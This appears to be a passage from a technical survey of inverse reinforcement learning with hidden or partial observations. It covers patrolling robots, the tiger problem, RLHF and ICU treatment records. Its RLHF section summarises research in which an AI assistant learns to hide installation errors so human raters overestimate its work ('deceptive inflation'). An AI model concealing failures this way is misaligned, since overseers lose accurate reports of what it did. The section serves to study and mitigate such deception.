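Expectation-maximisation did as well as the method that knew the grip, but it recovered the behaviour better than the reward. It put more than thirty times as much weight on handling red balls gently as on handling green ones gently, although the person took care with both. The small positive weight for green balls was just enough for this robot to handle them gently, but a slightly greater risk of dropping gently held balls could have made a firm grip the better choice. Each method learned from a single sorting session, so we can't conclude much from the exact numbers of damaged balls.

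### Readings that may be wrong

A sensor can also give a reading at every step without being reliable. Osa and colleagues describe a model that Kitani and colleagues developed in 2012 to forecast people's movements from noisy images. It adds one more feature to the maximum entropy formula, the logarithm of the probability of the sensor readings:

P(path | readings) ∝ exp(w·φ(path) + Σ log P(reading | state))

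Here the extra feature has a weight of 1, so each path's usual score is multiplied by the probability that the path would have produced the readings. Suppose a blurred image fits cell 3 twice as well as cell 4, but the estimated reward makes a path through cell 4 three times as likely as one through cell 3. The path through cell 4 is then 1.5 times as likely overall. The learner's estimate of the reward therefore affects its estimate of where the patroller was.

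The same formula also handles a completely hidden step. If someone blocks the camera, the blank image is equally likely wherever the demonstrator is, so it gives no information about the demonstrator's location. In the corridor, however, if the robot clearly sees that three cells are empty, it can infer that the patroller must be in cell 4 or 5.

Sound can help when a patroller is out of sight. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), Shahryari and Doshi consider an intruder who must stay hidden from a patroller and so rarely sees it, but can always hear it moving. They combine a model of what the intruder hears with expectation-maximisation. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends this approach to the causal version of maximum entropy.

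All these methods depend on knowing how often the sensor is wrong. The method in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) learns this from recordings made under controlled conditions, then keeps updating it. It also allows for readings caused by other objects in the room. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, the learner received 40 readings per step, shared among the demonstrator and the other objects. A learner that attributed all of them to the demonstrator made errors that grew rapidly as objects were added. With up to 13 other objects, a learner with rough information about where each reading came from did nearly as well as one that had the demonstrator's true path. Updating the sensor model can also make some hidden steps visible again. If a worker's body blocks the view of an object, the object's reflection in the chrome of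 a robot arm may still show where it is.

### Adding up every possible path

The third remedy doesn't produce filled-in counts at all. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, start from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and look for the single most probable reward, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. "Marginal" means that they sum over whatever is hidden:

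θ\* = argmax Pr(θ) Π Σ Pr(Y, Z | θ)

The product runs over recordings and the sum over ways of filling in each one. Pr(θ) is the prior. To allow for sensor noise, Suresh and Doshi expand the probability of a recording into

Σ Pr(s₁) Π π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This sum covers every sequence of true states and actions and every reading the learner might have received during the gap. The policy π is Boltzmann-rational, T is the transition model, and O gives the probability of reading oₜ when the true state and action are sₜ and aₜ. The last step has no transition factor. The learner starts with weights drawn from the prior and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the total probability.

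In the corridor, this makes the length of each gap informative. Suppose one reward gives the patroller a 90% chance of taking each step of the true lap and a 5% chance of each alternative. The five ways to reappear after four steps then have a total probability of 0.66. Suppose the patroller that dawdles in cell 4 has a 50% chance of standing still at each step there. It also stays out of sight for four steps on average, but the chance of exactly four is only 0.19. If the visible steps are equally likely under both rewards, each four-step gap multiplies the odds of the walk to cell 5 over dawdling by about 3.5. The method that compares visible counts can't use this difference, because both patrollers have the same average counts.

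Expectation-maximisation also uses the timing. Bogert and colleagues prove that, for maximum entropy paths, the weights that make the visible data most probable also satisfy their condition on expected counts. The second and third remedies therefore have closely related aims, but they differ in their model of behaviour, prior and search method.

Suresh and Doshi compared marginal MAP with expectation-maximisation on a 4-by-4 version of the drone problem, with 10 to 40% of the recording hidden and sensor noise of either 0 or 30%. They added the same sensor model to expectation-maximisation to make the comparison fair. Marginal MAP had a much lower inverse learning error, and its error rose less as more of the recording was hidden, although expectation-maximisation ran slightly faster. But only marginal MAP had a prior on the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement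 came from summing over paths.

In the larger test, a person picked onions off a conveyor belt, inspected them, and put the blemished ones in a bin and the good ones back on the belt. Passers-by sometimes blocked the camera. The 12 recordings had about four hidden states each, and Suresh and Doshi estimated the sensor noise at 30%. A robot then sorted 50 artificial onions using each of the two inferred rewards.

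| Result | Marginal MAP | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left out of the bin | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left out of the bin | 7 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned. Marginal MAP also had a lower inverse learning error and took less than a tenth of the computing time.

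### Guesses that support themselves

The learner fills in gaps using its current guess at the reward, so a bad guess can lead it to infer behaviour that seems to confirm the guess. Suppose the learner in the corridor starts with a weight of 1 on each move and 3 on turning round in cell 4. The E-step then gives a probability of 99% to the patroller turning round three times in cell 4, and less than 0.1% to the walk to cell 5. The M-step treats these inferred turns as data. The patroller also moves in view, so visible steps can correct a bad weight on moving, but they provide much weaker evidence about behaviour that occurs only out of sight.

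The two steps may therefore settle on a *local optimum*, a set of weights that no small change would improve, although quite different weights would fit better. In the drone test, Bogert and colleagues restarted their method from ten random sets of weights and kept the result with the highest entropy. Restarting makes a poor result less likely, but it multiplies the computing time and doesn't guarantee the best answer. Suresh and Doshi criticise expectation-maximisation for getting stuck at local optima, but their own step-by-step search can get stuck too.

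An error in the transition model also distorts the learner's inference about what a patroller did while out of sight. If the patroller's wheels slip once, it reappears after five steps instead of four. A learner that assumes the wheels never slip has to attribute the delay to a choice, such as standing still, and adjusts the reward to fit. With a complete recording, it would at least see the attempted move that failed. In *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL* (2015), Bogert and Doshi dropped the assumption that the learner knows how often the patrollers' actions fail. That removes one source of error, but the learner must then estimate the failure rate from the same incomplete recordings.

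### Long gaps and short deadlines

The number of ways to fill a gap grows exponentially with its length. If a patroller could be in any of 20 hidden states and take any of four actions, there are 80 combinations per step and about 10¹⁹ for a ten-step gap. For two patrollers that can affect each other, the number is about 10³⁸. The transition model rules out most of these, but often too many remain to check one by one.

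A standard algorithm, forward-backward message passing, avoids listing the paths by carrying probabilities from one step to the next. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the gap, but exponentially with the number of patrollers. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) therefore uses *Gibbs sampling*, which fills the gap at random, then repeatedly redraws each hidden state and action using the steps around it. The average feature counts over many such paths approximate the expected counts in the E-step.

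They tested this in the corridor with a limit of 25 minutes per run. The robot watched for up to six minutes, spent about eight to ten minutes on inference and planning, and then waited for a safe moment to go. They ran each setting 230 times. When little of the corridor was visible, redrawing one patroller's state and action together at each step was the most accurate method. It also had the best overall success rate. Redrawing three steps or both patrollers at once took so long that many runs hit the limit. The older method of comparing visible cells ran out of time least often, but its inferences were less reliable. With real robots and six minutes of watching, the sampling methods did better than in simulation, perhaps because the simulations shared the computer's processor with other programs.

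Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saved time by processing one recording at a time. After each recording, the learner keeps the weights and a running average of the expected counts, and it starts the next recording from those weights. This was up to four times as fast as starting again with all the data, and about as accurate. The older method ran out of time in more than half of the runs when little was visible, and in 10% when everything was visible. Its success rate never exceeded 40%, while the new method reached about 65% with full visibility. The time limit can't fully explain this difference, because the older method would have reached at most 50% with full visibility even if every timed-out run had succeeded.

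When recordings have gaps and are processed one at a time, the running average includes steps that the learner filled in with its earlier, worse guesses. The learner never revises these steps, and later recordings only reduce their share of the average. Arora and colleagues prove that the inferred reward eventually explains the data almost as well as the true one, but their bound is loose. Even with nothing hidden, six features and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound requires about 39,000 recordings to guarantee with 95% confidence that the loss in log-likelihood is at most 1. It also doesn't measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) reports that the method learned more accurately than a leading online imitation method.

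Marginal MAP reduces computation by searching from both ends of a gap. In the published 2022 version of their paper, Suresh and Doshi explain that the learner lists the readings that could follow the last one before the gap, then those that could lead to the first one after it, and keeps only those on both lists. In the worst case, computation still grows exponentially with half the length of the gap. Suresh and Doshi also mention a method by Mai and colleagues that handles missing steps by solving a system of linear equations, but it works only if the demonstrator never returns to an earlier state, and a patroller returns to earlier states on every lap.

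### When the gap depends on the action

The third remedy treats a blocked camera as uninformative about what the demonstrator was doing. This is reasonable if passers-by block the view at random, but the worker's own body might block it when they reach for the bin. Suppose a worker bins half of the onions, and the camera misses 80% of those actions but only 20% of the returns to the belt. Of every 100 onions, the recordings then show ten going into the bin and 40 going back. Without other evidence about the gaps, a learner that assumes they are random will fill them in at the same rate and estimate that the worker bins only 20% of the onions. More recordings would increase its confidence in this wrong estimate. To correct it, the learner needs a model of how the view gets blocked, just as the robot in the corridor has a model of which cells it can't see.

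Filling in missing data also requires some trace of it, such as the length of a gap or the time a grip takes. There may be no such trace if the recordings omit the same fact at every step, as hospital records omit some of what clinicians know. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how much the observations may be missing.

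## Demonstrators who cannot see the full state

The patrolling robots always knew their own positions, even when the watching robot did not, but sometimes the demonstrator lacks information. In the tiger problem, a standard test for planning under uncertainty, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and produces a sound from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random and the game restarts.

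If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the right-hand door is safe with probability 85%, and opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After a second sound from the left, the probability is 97% and opening the door is worth about +6.7. With a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the door on the side with fewer sounds.

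Now suppose the learner can see the tiger and assumes that the agent can too. It sees the agent listen 2.7 times on average before opening a door, although the safe door was there to be opened at once. If the learner knows that the safe door is worth 10 and uses a Boltzmann model with α = 1, it infers these rewards:

| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | 11.0 |
| Open the safe door | 10 | 10 (given) |
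| Open the tiger's door | −100 | 6.5 |

The learner infers a positive reward for listening and only a small penalty for tigers. The best policy under these inferred rewards is to listen for ever, which is worth −4 under the true rewards. More recordings would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

### Acting on a belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, extends an ordinary decision process with a set of observations, the probability O(z | s′, a) of observing z when action a leads to state s′, and the probabilities b₀ of the possible starting states. In the tiger problem, the states are the tiger's two positions and the observations are the two sounds.

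The agent can't choose its action by the true state, so it uses its belief state b, the probability it gives to each state. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The sum runs over the states the agent might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a first sound from the left raises the belief that it is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

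The belief summarises everything the agent has done and observed, so the problem becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average reward across the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so opening a door after one sound has a reward of −6.5. This process is difficult to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two doors.

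### When the learner has the whole policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to demonstrators who cannot see the full state. Apart from the reward, the learner is given everything about the POMDP, including how reliable the observations are.

In the first version, the learner also has the demonstrator's complete policy, written as a *finite-state controller*, a small machine in which each node names an action and has an arrow to the next node for each possible observation. The tiger policy needs five nodes: one for listening when neither side leads, two for listening when one side is ahead by one sound, and two for opening the doors. Such a controller is available when, for example, engineers have written the rules of a telephone dialogue system by hand and want to know what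 reward those rules imply.

The learner looks for rewards under which no rival machine does better than the demonstrator's at any belief the demonstrator reaches. There are infinitely many rivals, so Choi and Kim tried three ways of choosing a finite set. The first changes what the demonstrator does at one step, in every possible way. The second adds a new node, with every possible action and every combination of arrows. The third mostly redirects one arrow at a time. It relies on a theorem about POMDPs, which guarantees that if a missing node would be useful, redirecting one arrow of some existing node reveals an improvement.

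| Problem | Rivals, first way | Rivals, second way | Rivals, third way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| Rock sampling | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |
| Heaven or hell | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |

In the rock-sampling problem, a rover on a 4-by-4 map has to find out from a distance which of three rocks are worth collecting. In the heaven-or-hell problem, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. Only the third method could handle this second problem, and it took about six seconds.

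Many rewards pass these tests. If we fix listening at −1 and the safe door at 10, the five-node tiger policy is optimal for any tiger penalty between about 34 and 164. Choi and Kim choose the reward that gives the demonstrator's policy the largest total margin over competing policies, and they favor rewards that are mostly zero. In the tiger problem, this gave listening a reward of 0. They then used potential shaping to return listening to −1, which put the safe door at 5.68 and the tiger at −100. This reward leads to exactly the right policy. Another reward, with 3.05 for listening, 10 for the safe door and −100 for the tiger, is slightly closer to the true reward in Euclidean distance, but its best policy earns only 1.02 instead of 1.93.

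In four of the five test problems, the learned reward led to a policy as good as the demonstrator's. In the rock-sampling problem, the demonstrator's policy was optimal under the learned reward, but so was another policy whose true value was 13.4 lower than the demonstrator's 21.1. In the heaven-or-hell problem, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the learned reward gave +1 for particular moves along the demonstrator's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. An agent that already knew where heaven was might therefore still visit the priest first. With a correct model of what the demonstrator could see, a learner can explain information-gathering without assuming that the demonstrator likes it, but it won't necessarily find that explanation.

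### When the learner has recordings

In the second version, the learner has only recordings of the demonstrator's actions and observations. It uses the update formula to calculate the belief at every step. It then runs the usual loop with beliefs in place of states, guessing weights, solving for a policy and comparing it with the demonstrator's. One method compares values at every belief in the recordings. The other two compare feature counts and differ only in how they calculate the new weights. Each learner received 2,000 recordings. Each score is the true value of the policy that the learned reward produces.

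| Problem | Number of features | Demonstrator | Compares values | Compares counts | Compares counts, simpler calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Heaven or hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock sampling | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| Rock sampling | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

The method that compares values did badly with the longest list of features. Choi and Kim suggest that weights very different from the true ones can still produce almost the same values, so a small difference in values is weak evidence that the weights are right.

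The tiger problem took between 4 and 10 seconds. Rock sampling, with only 129 states, took more than two hours with the shortest list of features and between eight and nine hours in the slowest case. On average, re-solving the POMDP for each new guess took 79% of the time. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) introduced a faster solver that did better than the leading alternatives on problems with many states and observations.

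The learner in this version has to know what the demonstrator perceived. This is easy to record if the demonstrator is a robot with a microphone. If it is an animal, an experimenter who plays sounds to it knows what the loudspeaker played but doesn't know what the animal heard.

### Perceptions nobody recorded

*Inverse rational control* treats an animal's perceptions as hidden data. It assumes the animal acts rationally on its own internal model of the task, which may be wrong about the effects of its actions and the accuracy of its perceptions. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a version for continuous movement and tested it on a task that neuroscientists already use with animals. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual world. The animal steers towards that spot and earns a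 reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to estimate its position from the apparent flow of the ground, and it becomes less certain the further it goes.

The experimenter sees the true positions and the actions. Everything unknown about the animal, including its perceptual noise and what it finds rewarding, goes into a list of parameters θ. The method has three steps:

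1. Train a single neural network on the task under many settings of θ, with θ as one of its inputs, so that it can act as any animal in the family.
2. Using the current guess at θ, draw 50 possible sequences of what the animal perceived, and work out the belief that each would have produced.
3. Adjust θ to increase the total of log O(o | s; θ) + log π(a | b; θ) over these sequences. The first term is the probability of the perceptions given the true state, and the second is the probability of the actions given the beliefs. Then return to step 2.

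This method uses expectation-maximisation, as Bogert and colleagues did for hidden steps of a patrol, but here the hidden data are perceptions. Because the network has already learned to act under every θ, the learner doesn't need to solve a new POMDP for each guess. From 500 recorded trials, each with about 5 to 15 steps, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones. Animals repeat this task hundreds of times, so the amount of data is realistic. But the demonstrator was a simulated agent from the same family as the learner's model, so the test doesn't show what happens when a real animal falls outside that family.

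Recordings of human movement also leave out the muscle commands, since a camera shows only where an arm went. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) use positions alone to estimate the penalties a person places on effort and on arriving too fast, and the noise in the person's movements and perceptions. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over what the person believes. At each step, it predicts the next position from that distribution, scores the prediction against the recording, and uses the recorded position to update the distribution.

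They simulated 100 people with different parameters on each of four tasks, with 50 recordings per person. They compared their method with a maximum causal entropy method that does not model partial observability. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true parameter.

| Task | With a model of perception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
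| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The comparison method also had to work with estimated muscle commands, which explains part of the gap. But on the reaching task, its noise estimates were still poor even when Straub and colleagues gave it the true commands.

Straub and colleagues' last test resembles the tiger problem. A simulated agent has to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side, and it sees its own position less clearly the further it is from the light. It first walks away from the target towards the light, works out where it is, and then goes to the target. They let the learner consider a liking for the light as well as poor vision in the dark. Their method estimated roughly the right amount of perceptual noise and almost no liking for the light. The comparison method inferred that the agent wanted to be on the lit side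 of the room.

The method represents each belief as a single bell curve. That suits slight uncertainty about an arm's position, but it can't represent uncertainty about which of two doors a tiger is behind, and Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results in such cases. They also warn that several explanations may fit equally well when there are many unknown parameters.

### Caution or poor hearing

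This can happen with only two unknowns, as in the tiger problem. An agent that assigns a reward of −100 to meeting the tiger and believes each sound is 85% reliable opens a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. An agent that assigns only −30 and believes each sound is 75% reliable does the same, because it needs less certainty but also learns less from each sound.

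If the second agent really does hear worse, we can tell it from the first because it opens the tiger's door 10% of the time instead of 3%. But it may hear as well as the first agent and only underestimate its hearing. In that case the recordings of the two agents are identical, including the mistakes, and no amount of data from this game will distinguish them.

Changing the game can tell the two agents apart. If the experimenter gradually raises the reward for the safe door, the second agent starts opening after a single sound when the reward passes about 14, and the first only when it passes about 32. A more direct test removes the sounds. The experimenter tells each agent that a certain door is safe with probability 80% and lets it open the door or walk away with nothing. Opening is worth −12 to the first agent and +2 to the second, so only the second would open it. Showing the agents where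 the tiger is would not tell them apart, because both would open the safe door at once, but it would reveal an agent that listens for pleasure. Lighting the whole room evenly would be the same kind of test for the agent in the dark.

An experimenter who varies the rewards may not need to know how well the agent hears. The table shows the first agent's discounted feature counts when the safe door is worth 10 and when it is worth 40.

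| Count | Safe door worth 10 | Safe door worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds listened for | 3.23 | 2.29 |
| Safe doors opened | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| Tiger's doors opened | 0.023 | 0.257 |

When the safe door was worth 10, the agent could have behaved as it later did at 40, but it didn't. If L is the tiger's penalty and listening costs 1, then

10 × 0.75 − 0.023L − 3.23 ≥ 10 × 1.46 − 0.257L − 2.29

so L is at least 34. The opposite comparison at a reward of 40 shows that L is at most 125. A third recording at a reward of 20, where this agent still waits for a lead of two, raises the lower limit to about 65. The reliability of the sounds appears nowhere in the calculation.

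Economists call this kind of argument *revealed preference*. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to stopping problems, where an agent gathers evidence until it decides to act. Examples include choosing between hypotheses, searching for a target and detecting a sudden change. The method aims to recover the agent's costs of continuing and stopping. Krishnamurthy mainly wants to infer what an adversary's radar is trying to achieve, when the analyst is unlikely to know how noisy its receiver is. Revealed-preference methods first test whether any reward could explain all the choices, then return all the rewards that do.

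The argument assumes that the agent expects the results it actually gets. Suppose an agent hears well but underestimates how well it hears, and its penalty for meeting the tiger is 30. It would start opening a door after one sound by the time the reward reached 20. Applying the same inequalities to its choices at rewards of 10 and 20 would wrongly put the penalty between 34 and 65.

### People who judge what they cannot see

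A person who rates an AI system's work can be in the same position as the agent at the doors. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs or action sequences, a learner infers a reward from their choices, and the AI system is trained to maximise that reward. The usual learner assumes that people saw everything that mattered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption is false.

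In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on someone's computer, and the person sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, either the assistant never tried to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the person, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with an error message −4, and a hidden failure −5. Half of all attempts fail. The person trusts the assistant and thinks there is only a 10% chance that a log with no mention of the software means a hidden failure, so they rate such a log at −0.5.

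| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

The assistant therefore learns to hide errors. With these numbers, it would stop only if the person thought that at least 80% of silent logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant makes people overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and gets better ratings. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, *overjustification*. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a person who distrusts silence rewards the assistant for filling the log with details the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, any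 policy that training produces, unless it is the best one, shows at least one of these faults.

The obvious remedy is to model the person's beliefs. Let G be the true return of each possible course of events, and let the matrix B hold the probability that the person gives to each course of events after each observation. The person then prefers observation o to o′ with probability

σ(β [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

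where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A learner that knows B can ask which returns explain the choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine G, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The left-hand side is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that leave all the person's expected returns the same. If this set contains only zero, the learner can recover the true returns.

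The example with the overlong log meets this condition, but the one with hidden errors doesn't. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the assistant added the command that hides errors. Suppose the person thinks the assistant added it in 10% of successes. A value of 6 for every success would then explain their ratings, but so would a value of 60 for successes with the command and 0 for those without it. Even with an exact model of the person's beliefs, a learner that settles on the second explanation will train the assistant to hide errors.

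Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, at two levels of trust each. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that was given the person's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the theory had not settled whether the method would succeed, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors.

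Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a small enough error in B causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred returns. This is much better than Skalse and Abate's result for slightly wrong discount factors, because their examples rely on changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same, and the condition rules out any such change that would matter.

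A larger practical problem is that nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead represent a person's belief as a list of how strongly they think each feature is present. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Given their beliefs, a learner could attribute the reward to grasping.

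If "installed" and "error hidden" are the only features and the person never suspects a hidden error, their ratings don't show how much they would mind one. At least one observation has to make them suspicious. In general, the returns can be recovered when the person's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can really occur. Lang and Forré also show that the learner doesn't need the person's own list of features. It can use a different list if that list can express every reward and every pattern of feedback that the person's list allows, and if it meets the same condition. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

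In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that someone still has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a second model to examine the full record of what the AI system did and report any deception.

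## Hospital records that omit what clinicians knew

A clinician who examines a patient and talks to the family learns things that the hospital's database doesn't record. The learner therefore lacks information that the demonstrator, here the clinician, had, which is the reverse of the example with the tiger's doors.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give a simple example. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the database omits blood pressure.

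To the learner, all these patients look the same, and 75% of them received B. In a Boltzmann model with α = 1, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values, so

value of B − value of A = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The learner infers that B is better for every patient and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions are mistakes. The best policy under the inferred reward gives everyone B, which is wrong for every patient with low pressure.

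### The smallest change to the reward

The same data also fit a second explanation, in which the doctors are right and the records are incomplete. Benac and colleagues say that which explanation we choose depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors. They trust the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the doctors' decisions to be near-optimal.

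To measure this, they give each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustment zₙ to the reward. They then look for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look near-optimal:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖ over all adjustments z and shared parameters θ

subject to Σ d(aₙₜ, π(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is what the database contains at step t, aₙₜ is the recorded action, and θ describes the part of the reward that all episodes share. π is the best policy for the adjusted reward, and d measures the mismatch between that policy and the recorded action, for example by the negative logarithm of the action's probability. ζ is the maximum acceptable mismatch. If every z is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If ζ is zero, the adjustments may have to encode everything the doctors did.

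In the example, suppose we want the model to give every recorded treatment a probability of at least 95%. That treatment then needs an advantage of ln 19, or about 2.9. Patients who received B already have 1.1 of this from the shared reward, so they need an adjustment of 1.8. Patients who received A need 4.0, because the adjustment must first cancel B's advantage. The average adjustment is 2.4 per patient.

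The adjustments don't identify the missing fact. A patient whose reward shifts towards A might have had low blood pressure, an allergy to B or anything else that made A the better choice.

### Local adjustments in two phases

The size of an adjustment is meaningful only if its effect on the reward has a fixed scale. If the reward contained a term φz with an adjustable weight φ, the learner could halve every z and double φ without changing any behaviour. By repeating this, it could make the missing information look arbitrarily small.

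Benac and colleagues therefore add the adjustments directly to the reward, through a set of *kernels*:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The shared reward r̄ is a neural network. Each kernel κ is a bell-shaped bump around a point μₖ in the space of recorded observations, and all episodes share the same bumps. Each episode has a separate coefficient for every combination of bump and action. A coefficient of 2 adds 2 to the action's reward at the centre of the bump, 1.2 at a distance of one width, and 0.02 at three widths.

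The bumps are local so that the method can show where the records are insufficient. With them, the learner also doesn't need a separate adjustment for every possible set of vital signs. Each coefficient counts once per episode, however many decisions it affects, because one missing fact can influence a patient's treatment for days.

In the first phase, the learner sets all adjustments to zero and fits the shared reward as well as it can. It has no transition model, so it uses recorded transitions and penalises Q-values that violate the Bellman equation. In the second phase, it freezes the shared reward and minimises

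action mismatch + λ × Bellman error + α × size of adjustments + β × drift

The drift term measures how far the Q-values with zero adjustment have moved from those of the first phase. Without it, the learner could improve its fit by changing the Q-values for everyone, and the adjustments would look too small.

Freezing the shared reward can make the two phases overstate the smallest possible change. In the example with A and B, the original problem also allows the learner to raise B's shared advantage from 1.1 to 2.9. Only the patients who received A would then need an adjustment, of 5.9 each, and the average adjustment would fall from 2.4 to 1.5.

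### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

The first tests used simulated agents moving around a square. Each agent went up to a central area and then turned left or right, depending on a fact hidden from the learner. In two harder versions, the agent also made a second turn, which depended on the same hidden fact in one version and on a separate hidden fact in the other.

The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour and a monthly decision, over 30 months, about whether to give chemotherapy. Benac and colleagues hid different sets of measurements from the learner. They generated 500 episodes per environment for the navigation tasks and the simulator.

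The real data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a hospital in Boston. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 hourly steps. At each step, clinicians could give intravenous fluid, a *vasopressor* (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), both or neither. The full records contain the time and 14 clinical variables, including blood pressure.

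In the table, a match means the model's preferred action was the recorded one. The navigation figures cover only the areas where agents had to choose a turn.

| Test | Matches without adjustments | Matches with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
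| Cancer, one weak feature hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The adjustment was larger when more useful information was missing. Adding a second turn made no difference when the same hidden fact decided both turns, but adding a second hidden fact more than doubled the adjustment. In intensive care, adding features only weakly related to treatment hardly changed the adjustment, whereas adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. The large adjustments also occurred near the points where the learner's ordinary predictions failed, which were around months 3, 9 and 22 in the cancer simulator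 when the learner was given only the time. Benac and colleagues ran each test on a single set of demonstrations and give no error bars, so small differences, such as that between 1.1 and 1.2, may be due to chance.

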